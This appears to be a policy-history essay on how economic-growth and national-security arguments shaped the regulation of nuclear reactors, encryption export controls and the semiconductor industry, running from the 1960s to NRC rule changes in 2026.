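American utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Most of the new plants would be at least four times as powerful as any then running. Between 1965 and 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its workload grew by about 600%, and the average time to process a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive called the process "a modern day Spanish Inquisition". Industry's case for lighter regulation had become an argument about economic growth, based less on competition with the Soviet Union and more on power shortages and the cost of delay.

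The larger reactors also undermined an assumption behind the safety rules. Regulators had treated the *containment building*, the heavy structure around a reactor, as a final barrier that would hold even if the fuel melted. In the mid-1960s the ACRS warned that molten fuel from a large reactor might burn through it, and in 1967 an AEC task force accepted that this could happen. From then on, public safety depended on the emergency cooling system, which was meant to prevent a meltdown by flooding the core with water if the normal supply failed.

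The AEC had hardly tested these emergency cooling systems. It had planned an experimental reactor in Idaho to test them, but it kept diverting its funding to the development of fast breeder reactors, which Seaborg called "a priority national goal". In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a small, electrically heated model. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it flowed out of the broken pipe without reaching the core.

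The test result surprised the investigators and threw doubt on the methods engineers used to predict accidents. It did not prove that the cooling systems in real plants would fail, because the model core was nine inches long, against 144 inches in a power reactor, and water flowed through it differently. The AEC tried to keep the result quiet, even from the Joint Committee. Utilities were demanding faster licences, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder programme. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim cooling standards, before its own task force had finished studying the problem. The standards would force some plants to run at lower power. News of the tests came out anyway, and critics demanded a halt to new licences.

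The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) feared that full reviews would delay its licences, so it planned to rely on other agencies' assessments and to consider environmental issues in a hearing only if someone raised them. Environmentalists sued over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, and on 23 July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled against the AEC, writing that its interpretation "makes a mockery of the Act".

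James Schlesinger, who became chairman shortly afterwards, chose not to appeal. That October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". He said the AEC had been right to protect nuclear power in its early years, but that the industry was nearly mature and the AEC should now act as a referee.

He could not restore public trust. The AEC opened hearings on emergency cooling in early 1972, hoping to settle the question for all plants at once. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half and filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC's own experts disagreed in public about whether the interim standards were good enough. The final rule made only small revisions, though Walker and Wellock consider them important. Meanwhile, the AEC had announced plans to store highly radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine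 without a thorough geological study. It had to abandon the site in 1972, when the objections of the state geologist and other scientists proved correct.

One of the AEC's complaints about competitiveness proved easy to satisfy. Nuclear plants discharge more waste heat into rivers than coal plants do, which can harm fish. The AEC opposed bills that would let it regulate this heat unless fossil-fuel plants had to meet the same conditions. This was a design objection, because a specific change to the bills would win the agency's support. Congress eventually passed legislation that covered most fossil-fuel plants too. Utilities had also found that lawsuits and delays cost more than cooling towers, and the dispute faded.

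By then many critics were calling for an end to the dual mandate, which one of them compared to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". But Congress acted only after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, when people who wanted more nuclear power had their own reason to break up the agency. Nixon asked for a separate regulator partly because he thought it would license plants faster. Chet Holifield, who had tried to speed up reactor construction in 1956, sponsored the House bill, according to the White House memorandum *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) opens by invoking "the general welfare and the common defense and security".

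President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. It divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which would regulate civilian nuclear power, and an energy research agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Safety critics won this separation with the help of an energy security argument, and some of their allies expected it to produce more reactors. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle 2025), the first detailed history of the breakup, follows the successor agencies into the early 1980s, when both the NRC and the Department of Energy survived attempts to dismantle them.

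### Did the later rules cost too much?

Nuclear power has killed few people for the amount of electricity it produces. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour, including the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents, compared with roughly 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. If a safety rule stops a reactor and a coal plant runs in its place, the rule may cause more deaths than it prevents. This is a safety argument and doesn't depend on national security or economic growth.

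Some of the rules had little measurable benefit. In 1971 the AEC proposed cutting the permitted radioactive releases from nuclear plants by a factor of about 100. Most plants were already releasing less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases. Two scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, had claimed that the existing limits could cause tens of thousands of cancers a year, but they had assumed that the whole population would receive the maximum dose. Most radiation specialists thought the risk was far smaller. The AEC tightened the limits anyway, partly to reassure the public.

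The Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania in March 1979 can support either side. About half of the reactor's core melted, yet the containment held. Less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million curies in the reactor, and careful studies over two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. But regulators had thought such a severe accident was almost impossible. The emergency cooling system started correctly, but the operators misread their instruments and reduced its flow to a trickle.

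The NRC responded with stricter operator training, more inspectors and a requirement that utilities plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles of a plant. The training and inspections addressed failures that had already happened. The evacuation rule had the side effect of letting state governments obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning. New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which never entered commercial service.

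It is harder to establish how much safety rules raised the price of nuclear power. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) analysed five decades of American data and found that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulations explained only part of that rise. Regulation may also have caused some of the indirect costs, since inspections and design changes keep crews waiting.

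Comparisons with the 1960s also exaggerate the increase. General Electric and Westinghouse sold their early plants at fixed prices to create a market and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. Utilities paid much less for these plants than they cost to build.

The rules probably made nuclear power more expensive, and some were not worth the expense. But the AEC's haste was one reason the public demanded them. When the agency hid the results of the cooling tests to protect its programme, it confirmed what its critics had been saying, and people became less willing to believe even its accurate assurances. Libby feared that safety rules would kill the industry, but some early ones may have had a negative q in the break-even calculation, because they would have protected it.

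### Executive Order 14300

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without regard for the "severe domestic and geopolitical costs". Its reasons for reform include independence from geopolitical rivals, "tens of thousands of high-paying jobs" and electricity for artificial intelligence. These repeat the growth and security arguments of the 1950s, with China and Russia presumably replacing the Soviet Union. The order gives only one sentence, with no figures, to the argument that other energy sources also harm people's health, although that is the best reason to think that the NRC has been too strict.

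The order's main evidence is that the United States authorised the construction of 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. This does not show that the NRC caused the decline, because the NRC can only approve reactors that companies want to build, and American utilities stopped ordering them after 1978, a year before Three Mile Island. The law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026) that the NRC created a special office for new reactors in 2006, when applications were increasing, and later closed it after natural gas prices fell.

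The order gives the NRC 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, roughly as long as the AEC took in 1970 to process a construction permit alone. It also directs the NRC to cut the ACRS to the minimum the law allows, reconsider its radiation standards, and work on the new rules with the "DOGE Team", part of the administration's cost-cutting programme.

Most importantly, the order requires that the NRC's mission "include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and that the agency weigh the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power when it makes licensing decisions. It cites a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to limit those benefits unnecessarily. The order restores part of the AEC's dual mandate. The NRC still does not fund reactor development or make weapons, so its conflict of interest is smaller than the AEC's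 was. But its staff again have to consider whether a safety requirement will slow the industry down.

Supporters of nuclear power disagree about whether this will help. Third Way, a Washington think tank that favours new reactors, warns in *Trump Is Gutting the NRC* that White House influence over safety requirements could give opponents legal grounds to challenge licences, and so delay the projects the order is supposed to speed up. The Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* correctly replies that the NRC has never been fully independent of the rest of government. But the AEC lost public trust because people thought its role in promoting nuclear power was influencing its safety judgements, and this could happen again under a partly independent regulator.

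The NRC carried out much of the order through ordinary rulemaking. Its proposed rules were due by February 2026, but it did not publish its 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing until around the start of July, according to Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. On 22 October, a month before the deadline for completing all the rules, it finalised its first major change to reactor regulation under the order. Companies may now support a commercial application with test data from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has demonstrated. The order had directed the NRC not to revisit risks that those departments had already addressed. But under the final rule, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still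 makes its own evaluation. In the 1960s, such differences, especially in size, made experience with small reactors a poor guide to large ones.

The most disputed proposal concerns radiation. For about 50 years the NRC has required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to stay below fixed dose limits and also to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The ALARA principle rests on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, in proportion to its size. At low doses, scientists find it very hard to distinguish cancers caused by radiation from other cancers, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*. The order says that the model lacks a sound scientific basis, but the same lack of clear evidence makes it difficult to prove that a low dose is harmless.

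In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (McDermott, 2026) reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said this would remove "ambiguity" without lowering the standard. The industry's trade association promised to keep doses low anyway, and plants have a financial reason to do so because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that the NRC also wanted to raise one standard for radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. That increase is small in absolute terms, since a chest X-ray gives about 10 millirem and the overall limit for the public is 100.

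The change matters more for workers, whose limit is 5,000 millirem a year. The international radiation protection commission recommends an average of 2,000. The NRC earlier declined to adopt the lower figure, partly because workers were already receiving less than that. But ALARA was in force then, so that reason becomes weaker if the NRC abolishes the principle. Kathryn Higley, president of the national council on radiation protection, likes some parts of the proposal but says the United States may need to adopt the international limit if ALARA goes. Katy Huff, a former head of the Energy Department's nuclear office, had expected the NRC to keep the rule and define "reasonably" more clearly. That would address the industry's complaint about ambiguity with less risk to workers.

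On 12 November the NRC also announced a rule to narrow the work of the ACRS. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the agency receives significant objections. The committee will concentrate on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). It would still review a new design like the Detroit breeder. But its warning about meltdowns in the 1960s concerned larger versions of a familiar type of reactor. Whether it examines a similar case in future will depend on how broadly the NRC interprets "emerging".

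## How did commercial arguments defeat controls on encryption?

During the Cold War, American officials cited national security as a reason to regulate the nuclear industry lightly, but in the 1990s they used it to justify restricting software companies. The government limited exports of strong encryption because foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could use it to hide their communications. The companies countered with an argument about economic growth, saying that the limits would cost them sales and send jobs abroad. By January 2000 they had won most of what they wanted.

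Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. A computer stores the key as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption is well designed, an eavesdropper must try the keys one at a time.

A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with a single $83,000 graphics computer, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values. A billion of the student's computers would need roughly a million times the age of the universe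 to try them all.

Faster computers weaken long encryption keys only slowly. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, as the National Research Council assumed, each doubling offsets one bit of key length. A 128-bit key is 88 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so it would take 88 × 1.5 = 132 years to become as weak as a 40-bit key was in 1996.

### What American companies could sell abroad

American law classed most encryption products as munitions, because armies and diplomats had long been their main users and American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading other countries' messages. Companies needed a licence from the State Department to export them, and the department relied on the advice of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The National Research Council found that the controls served both to delay the spread of strong encryption and to let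 the government see and influence what companies were developing.

By the mid-1990s the export controls had several exceptions. Under a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys. They could also export encryption of any strength for use only in banking transactions, and products that checked a user's identity without keeping messages secret. The council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

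Officials told the council that they approved nearly all applications. Companies replied that they did not apply when the NSA had told them informally that a product would not be approved. Some also said they were afraid to criticise the system openly, in case the government held it against their next application.

No law restricted encryption inside the United States, but the export rules weakened it there too. Making and supporting two versions of a product is expensive, so many companies sold the weak one everywhere. Netscape made two versions of its web browser. It sold the strong one in shops and put a weak 40-bit one on the internet, where foreigners could download it. Most Americans used the download because it was more convenient.

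### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. Manufacturers would build it into telephones to encrypt calls strongly, but federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key and release it to police who had a court order, an arrangement called *key escrow*. A classified FBI report had warned the year before that unregulated encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, recalls Vice President Al Gore saying that key escrow avoided the unsatisfying compromises that every other option required. For *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin asked about a dozen people, including Baker, why the policy failed.

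Critics objected that foreigners would not buy a product if the American government held the keys, and that a store of keys would be worth stealing. In 1997 a group of leading cryptographers concluded that a system of escrowed keys on the scale the government needed would be very costly and make users less secure, and that nobody knew how to build one. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an industry-funded group, had coordinated their study, but the security argument did not depend on companies' sales.

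The administration changed the plan in 1996 so that private companies could hold the keys. That October, it also offered to let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop ones with *key recovery*, the new name for escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes this as an attempt to use export controls to influence what companies developed. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, which grew to more than fifty members. Many companies would evidently accept some government access in return for foreign sales.

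Other governments mostly refused to join. The OECD, a group of 29 mainly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. If these governments had adopted the same rule, it would have removed much of the companies' commercial objection, because their foreign competitors would also have had to escrow keys.

Baker still thinks that industry's claim about foreign buyers did not get enough scrutiny. For example, a company could have stored its Turkish customers' keys in Turkey, subject to Turkish court orders. This fairly challenges the premise that no better design existed, but it would not have answered the cryptographers' objections. Officials were also poorly placed to make the argument because, as Baker told Jarvis and Martin, nobody relies on the NSA for market studies.

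### The $60 billion forecast

Industry groups and researchers estimated what the controls would cost. The Software Publishers Association cited a survey by the National Computer Security Association. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, gave Congress its own figure. The Computer Systems Policy Project, which represented 13 large companies including IBM and AT&T, published the best-known forecast in December 1995. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, published what its main author called the first systematic calculation from outside the industry, according to *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998).

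| Estimate | What it measured | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Losses that companies knew of in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | Revenue at risk because companies could not sell strong encryption in general software worldwide | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of encryption products exposed by 2000 | $3–6 billion |
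| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | Annual sales of associated computer systems exposed by 2000 | $30–60 billion |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | Losses over five years, including effects on online trade and networking equipment | $35–95 billion |

The Computer Systems Policy Project called its figures "potential annual revenue exposure", meaning sales that the controls might affect. The *San Francisco Examiner* headlined its story "Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion", according to a copy that a reader signing as DRG (1996) sent to a mailing list. The article said that companies "will lose" as much as 30% of their expected computer sales, presenting the top of a range of possible losses as a prediction.

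The large gap between the project's two figures comes from how they count products in which encryption is only one feature. People buy a word processor to write documents, so the encryption in it may be worth very little. But a bank that insists on strong encryption may reject the whole product, and perhaps the computers that run it. It is also hard to tell why a sale was lost, since a customer who avoids American suppliers may object to the export rules or just to the price. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the low end, a few hundred million dollars a year, significant and likely to grow.

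Lost sales also overstate the loss to the country, because workers and capital that stop producing one export can usually produce something else. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls* cites an estimate of $500 million to $14 billion a year for losses from American export controls in general, and says the true cost is usually only a fraction of the lost exports. Nobody could test the forecast for 2000, because the government relaxed the rules at the start of that year.

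One German company's history is better evidence than any of these totals. Brokat, founded in 1994, offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within four years it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software, according to a government advisory committee. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, but had helped it win customers for its other products. So the industry was right that the damage could spread beyond encryption, though nobody could say how far.

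### What the 1996 study recommended

Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council's committee had security clearances and could examine the government's secret evidence, which critics of national security policy usually cannot see. They concluded that the classified details mattered for particular operations but were not essential to the argument about policy. After that, officials could not easily say that their critics would agree with them if they knew the secrets.

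The committee thought both sides were partly right. The controls had slowed the spread of encryption, since over half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States and very few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose software. But the major powers already used strong encryption of their own, which American export rules could not affect. Software is also much harder to control than a physical product such as an AI chip, because anyone with one copy abroad can make any number of others.

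It recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them, and opposed any ban on encryption within the United States. Under its proposal, products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American government cipher with a 56-bit key, would be easy to export. Breaking a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long as breaking a 40-bit one, and the committee expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade. But the proposed compromise was already too weak by 1998, when the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours.

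### A new licensing agency, a lawsuit and a deadlocked Congress

In November 1996 President Clinton moved the licensing of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, whose rules are more favourable to exporters. The victory for industry was smaller than it looked, because Clinton's order exempted encryption from Commerce's usual requirement to consider *foreign availability*. The order stated that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and it gave the Justice Department a say in licences.

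Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, had meanwhile challenged the rules in court, suing in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support. He had noticed that the government restricted encryption but not hash functions, which let a recipient check that nobody has altered a file. He had written a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into an encryption system, and spent several years failing to get permission to publish it.

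Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code, the text programmers write to create software, is speech protected by the First Amendment. She found the licensing system to be an unconstitutional *prior restraint*, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. She later ruled against the Commerce Department's version as well, and the government appealed. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel agreed with her, two to one, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

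Judge Charles Richey in Washington took the opposite view in 1996, when he dismissed a case brought by the engineer Philip Karn. Karn had asked to export a disk containing source code from a cryptography textbook. The government allowed anyone to export the book but classed the disk as a defence article. Richey called the export of the disk a "political question".

Members of Congress introduced bills that would have restricted encryption further and bills that would have freed nearly all of it, but none passed. Supporters of freer exports increasingly presented their bills as good for business as well as privacy. Senator Conrad Burns of Montana, for instance, argued that electronic commerce would not reach its potential until the federal government got "out of the way".

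### 805 foreign products

The number of encryption products on sale abroad was much easier to check than a forecast of lost revenue. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 from 35 countries, 22% more than in December 1997. They extended an existing database with web searches, trade publications and appeals to specialist mailing lists, and named every product in an appendix. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The team had bought or downloaded some of the foreign products over the years and judged them to be about as good, on average, as American ones.

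An industry lobby group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the survey, and two of the researchers worked for a company that sold encryption. Others could check the published list for bias, but the count had other limits. Only about a fifth of the products definitely used the stronger ciphers. The survey did not measure how many people used any of the products, and a more thorough search will find more products even if the market has not grown. When the National Research Council examined the brochures for some foreign products a few years earlier, it found serious flaws, including a British program that accepted a key of one character. It had no reason to think that similar American products were better.

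Foreign availability reduces the benefit of a control without reducing its cost. In the break-even calculation, H is now the intelligence and evidence that the export rules preserve. If a criminal can get equally good encryption from Finland, the rules preserve nothing in that case, but the American company still loses the sale. Counting foreign products isn't enough, because they must also be as good and as convenient as the American ones, and their governments must allow them to be exported.

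Those governments had been more permissive for most of the decade. In 1991 COCOM, which coordinated Western countries' export controls, stopped restricting mass-market encryption software. The United States kept its own stricter rules (Koops, *Crypto Law Survey*, 2005). In December 1998 American diplomats persuaded the 33 members of COCOM's successor to let governments review mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. This was a step towards a reciprocal rule, but each government could still decide what to approve.

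Lance Hoffman presented the survey at a Senate hearing on 10 June 1999, where it swayed at least one senator. The Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002) records John Kerry, a former prosecutor and a member of the Intelligence Committee, saying that he had hoped export controls could shape the foreign market but had changed his mind. He read out the figure of 805 products, quoted an Estonian company that advertised "No export restrictions", and said it was "time to reframe the debate on encryption".

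Kerry said that national security also depended on the long-term strength of American technology companies, and that having people abroad use American products had security value. The industry had already been making this argument. The trade association CCIA (1999), which later opposed the 2021 antitrust bills, said that the controls were "moving jobs and product development offshore" and that helping foreign competitors undermined national security.

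Companies could credibly say that the restriction on exporting encryption was bad for American security as well as for growth. The National Research Council had pointed out that American companies had to show the government how their products worked in order to export them, while foreign companies did not. If customers switched to foreign encryption, the NSA would know less about the products they used. By contrast, companies that talked about growth in the later dispute over foreign investment looked disloyal because they depended on Chinese money.

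At the June hearing the Clinton administration opposed the bill that Kerry was supporting, but three months later it announced that it would relax the controls itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the new rules took effect on 14 January 2000 and let companies export encryption of any key length, after a single technical review, to most users outside countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) says that the government kept the review before sale, required reports on exports, and still required licences for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern". The government had weakened the controls without abolishing them, much as the 1996 study had recommended, though it allowed far longer keys than the study had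 proposed.

### Commerce, courts or free software?

Jarvis and Martin conclude that the threat to the technology industry's growth was the decisive reason key escrow ended. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told them that the court cases never came up as a significant factor in the policy papers that went to the president. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, remembers Clinton telling him in late 1997 that Bidzos had the better argument, but that the heads of the CIA, NSA and FBI were all urging caution.

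Other participants disagree. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, thinks that the court rulings and public anger about privacy were the main cause. Baker doubts that privacy campaigners could have won alone, but says that "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". These accounts come from a few people remembering events more than twenty years later, and some of these people have reputations to protect. Bidzos, for example, gives much of the credit to his own lobbying network.

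The study also concerns key escrow, which the administration largely gave up before it freed exports. The courts probably had more influence on the 2000 rules. The government announced the changes only four months after the appeals panel ruled for Bernstein, and the new rules let people publish encryption source code on the internet without a prior review, as long as they notified the government. That concession closely follows Bernstein's complaint and did little for companies that sold finished products. The rest of the rules came much closer to what companies mainly wanted, which was easier exports of strong mass-market software.

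Free software seems to have mattered little as a direct threat to the controls. Philip Zimmermann's Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that spread around the world in the early 1990s, offered strong encryption, but most people could not work out how to use it. Baker says the NSA would happily have left encryption to amateurs if it could have kept out every company with more than $10 million in revenue, because it expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. But PGP did help the companies' argument by showing that the government could not stop code from crossing borders. Customs officials investigated its export for three years, and prosecutors then dropped the case.

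George Washington University later wrote that Hoffman's survey had "arguably" led to changes in the rules. Kerry's speech supports this claim, although he was one senator and the bill he backed never became law. The survey could have this effect only because the companies had already made foreign competition the central question.

### What police and intelligence agencies said they would lose

James Robinson, the head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told the Senate Commerce Committee that some criminals would get strong encryption whatever Congress did, but he worried that it would become easy to get. Police with a search warrant or a wiretap order would then be unable to read the evidence, he said, so they would prevent fewer crimes and convict fewer criminals. He said that investigators in the United States and abroad were already seeing such cases, but gave no figures.

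This argument is stronger than the count of foreign products suggests. Most people, including most criminals, use whatever security comes with their software, so a weak default can help the police even when a strong alternative is easy to download. Weak defaults also helped the NSA, since much of the foreign traffic it intercepted had no encryption at all. The National Research Council accepted that relaxing the rules would mean losing some intelligence, but thought that the ability to collect it would decline anyway.

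The early effect on wiretaps was small. American courts reported that investigators met encryption in 22 wiretaps in 2000 and could still read the messages in all of them. Those figures leave out seized computers and all foreign intelligence, where the losses may have been larger. Police complaints grew in the 2010s, when phone makers and messaging services began to encrypt data by default, which is roughly what Robinson had feared.

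### FREAK and Logjam

The weak encryption that the rules had required stayed in use long after 2000. Browsers and websites use a separate type of encryption to agree on a key before they exchange secret messages. This type needs much longer keys because an attacker can break it by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, without trying every key. The 1990s export rules limited these keys to 512 bits. Programmers added "export-grade" settings to meet the limit, and many websites still accepted them in 2015.

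In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could intercept a connection could alter its opening messages so that the website offered a 512-bit key. Several major browsers, including Apple's Safari, accepted this key although they had asked for a stronger one. The attacker could factor the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power and read the traffic. About a quarter of all servers that offered encrypted web connections were vulnerable at first, including the one for the NSA's public website.

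Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, attacked another way of agreeing on keys. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same few 512-bit numbers. An attacker could spend about a week on calculations for one of these numbers, and then need only a minute or two to break each connection that used it.

Website operators and browser makers share the blame, since they had 15 years to remove the old settings. The researchers demonstrated the attacks but did not show that criminals had used them. But the settings existed only because of the export rules, and they left Americans as exposed as anyone else. Neither the industry, when it forecast lost sales, nor the government, when it warned about lost evidence, had accounted for this risk.

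## How have chip-makers used growth and security arguments?

Chip-makers have opposed health and environmental rules, as well as export controls, which governments adopt for security reasons. In both kinds of dispute, they could argue that a country's military strength depends on its companies' success in selling chips, an idea that American officials accepted in the 1980s.

### Japan and the military value of chip sales

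In 1986 Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. The following February a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, argued that this was a military problem. American forces relied on better technology to win wars, it said, and the technology that mattered most was electronics, which depended on chips. A country could lead in chips only by making them in large volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough to pay for that. If American companies lost those customers, the armed forces would soon have to buy their best chips abroad.

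The task force had joined the growth argument to the security argument. If commercial sales are a military asset, then anything that raises a chip-maker's costs, including a rule about solvents, weakens the country's defences. The least certain step was from lost sales to military weakness, because Japan was an ally and had its own reasons to keep selling.

The government acted on the argument anyway. In 1987 the Japanese company Fujitsu gave up its bid for Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip-maker, after American officials objected, although Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled company. In 1988 Congress gave the president the power to block foreign takeovers on security grounds, which made the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) much more important. Fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a consortium in Austin, Texas, that worked on manufacturing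 methods. The Defense Department paid about $100 million a year, roughly half of Sematech's budget, until 1996.

American companies regained the lead in 1993, but Sematech's part in this is unclear. Intel was selling very profitable microprocessors by then, and South Korean companies were taking the memory market from Japanese ones. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech's members had cut their own research spending by about $300 million a year. The members probably spent less because they had stopped duplicating each other's work, but the subsidy did not increase the total amount of research.

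Public money also gave safety campaigners some influence over the industry. In the early 1990s they persuaded Congress to reserve about a tenth of Sematech's federal grant for research into cleaner production.

### Leaking tanks and miscarriages

In late 1981 Fairchild found that an underground tank at its San Jose plant had leaked tens of thousands of gallons of solvents, and that one of the solvents had reached a public drinking-water well. Inspectors then found leaks at many other electronics plants. Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley, still has more sites on the federal list of the worst toxic waste dumps than any other American county.

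State researchers found that women in the affected neighbourhood had miscarriages at more than twice the expected rate and babies with birth defects at about three times the expected rate. A later study made the leak a less likely cause, because it found no such increase in a second neighbourhood that had probably received more of the contaminated water. Regulators could act without settling the cause, since nobody wanted solvents in the water supply. Local governments soon required safer tanks with leak monitoring, California passed a similar law in 1983, and Congress followed in 1984. These rules passed even during some of the industry's worst years of competition with Japan, because officials could measure the solvent in the wells and better tanks could fix the problem.

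Harm inside the factories was harder to prove. Workers in a *fab*, the part of a plant that builds circuits on silicon wafers, handled ethylene glycol ethers, solvents that damaged reproduction in laboratory animals. The computer company Digital Equipment commissioned the first study of miscarriages after workers at its plant in Hudson, Massachusetts, noticed how many they were having. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and IBM paid for two larger studies, whose results came out in 1992.

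| Sponsor | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment | Interviews at one plant | 7 of 18 pregnancies miscarried among women in one fab area and 5 of 16 in another, against 18% of about 400 in the comparison group |
| SIA, looking back | Interviews and medical records from 14 companies | 15.0% of fab workers' pregnancies miscarried, against 10.4% of other workers' |
| SIA, looking forward | Regular urine tests to catch very early losses | 12 of 19 fab workers' pregnancies miscarried, against 15 of 33 |
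| IBM | Interviews about pregnancies in the 1980s at two plants | Women with the highest exposure to glycol ethers had 2.8 times the usual risk |

The Digital Equipment figures are based on only a few pregnancies, and women who feared the chemicals may have remembered their miscarriages better than other women did. The IBM result is stronger because the risk was highest among the women most exposed to one chemical that was already suspected of causing harm.

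*Semiconductor Work and the Risk of Spontaneous Abortion* (Kim, Sung and colleagues, 2019) combined six studies of women who worked between 1980 and 1993. Fab workers had a 29% higher risk of miscarriage than other workers, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 5% to 57%. The four cohort studies, which compared groups of workers, found a 43% increase. The two case-control studies, which started from women who had miscarried, found no significant difference. Kim and colleagues considered none of the six studies high quality. Together, the studies make it likely that fab work raised the risk in those years, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

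Companies in this dispute argued mostly about the evidence and said much less about jobs or Japan. Their doubts about the Digital Equipment study were reasonable, but better studies took five years, and women kept working with the solvents in the meantime. AT&T moved pregnant women out of its fabs in 1987, which did not protect women who did not yet know they were pregnant. After the 1992 results, the SIA and IBM moved to replace the glycol ethers with safer solvents. The federal workplace safety agency proposed stricter exposure limits in 1993 but dropped the proposal ten years later because companies had largely stopped using the chemicals. The workers got most of the protection they needed without a rule, but only after the industry had paid for studies that confirmed the danger.

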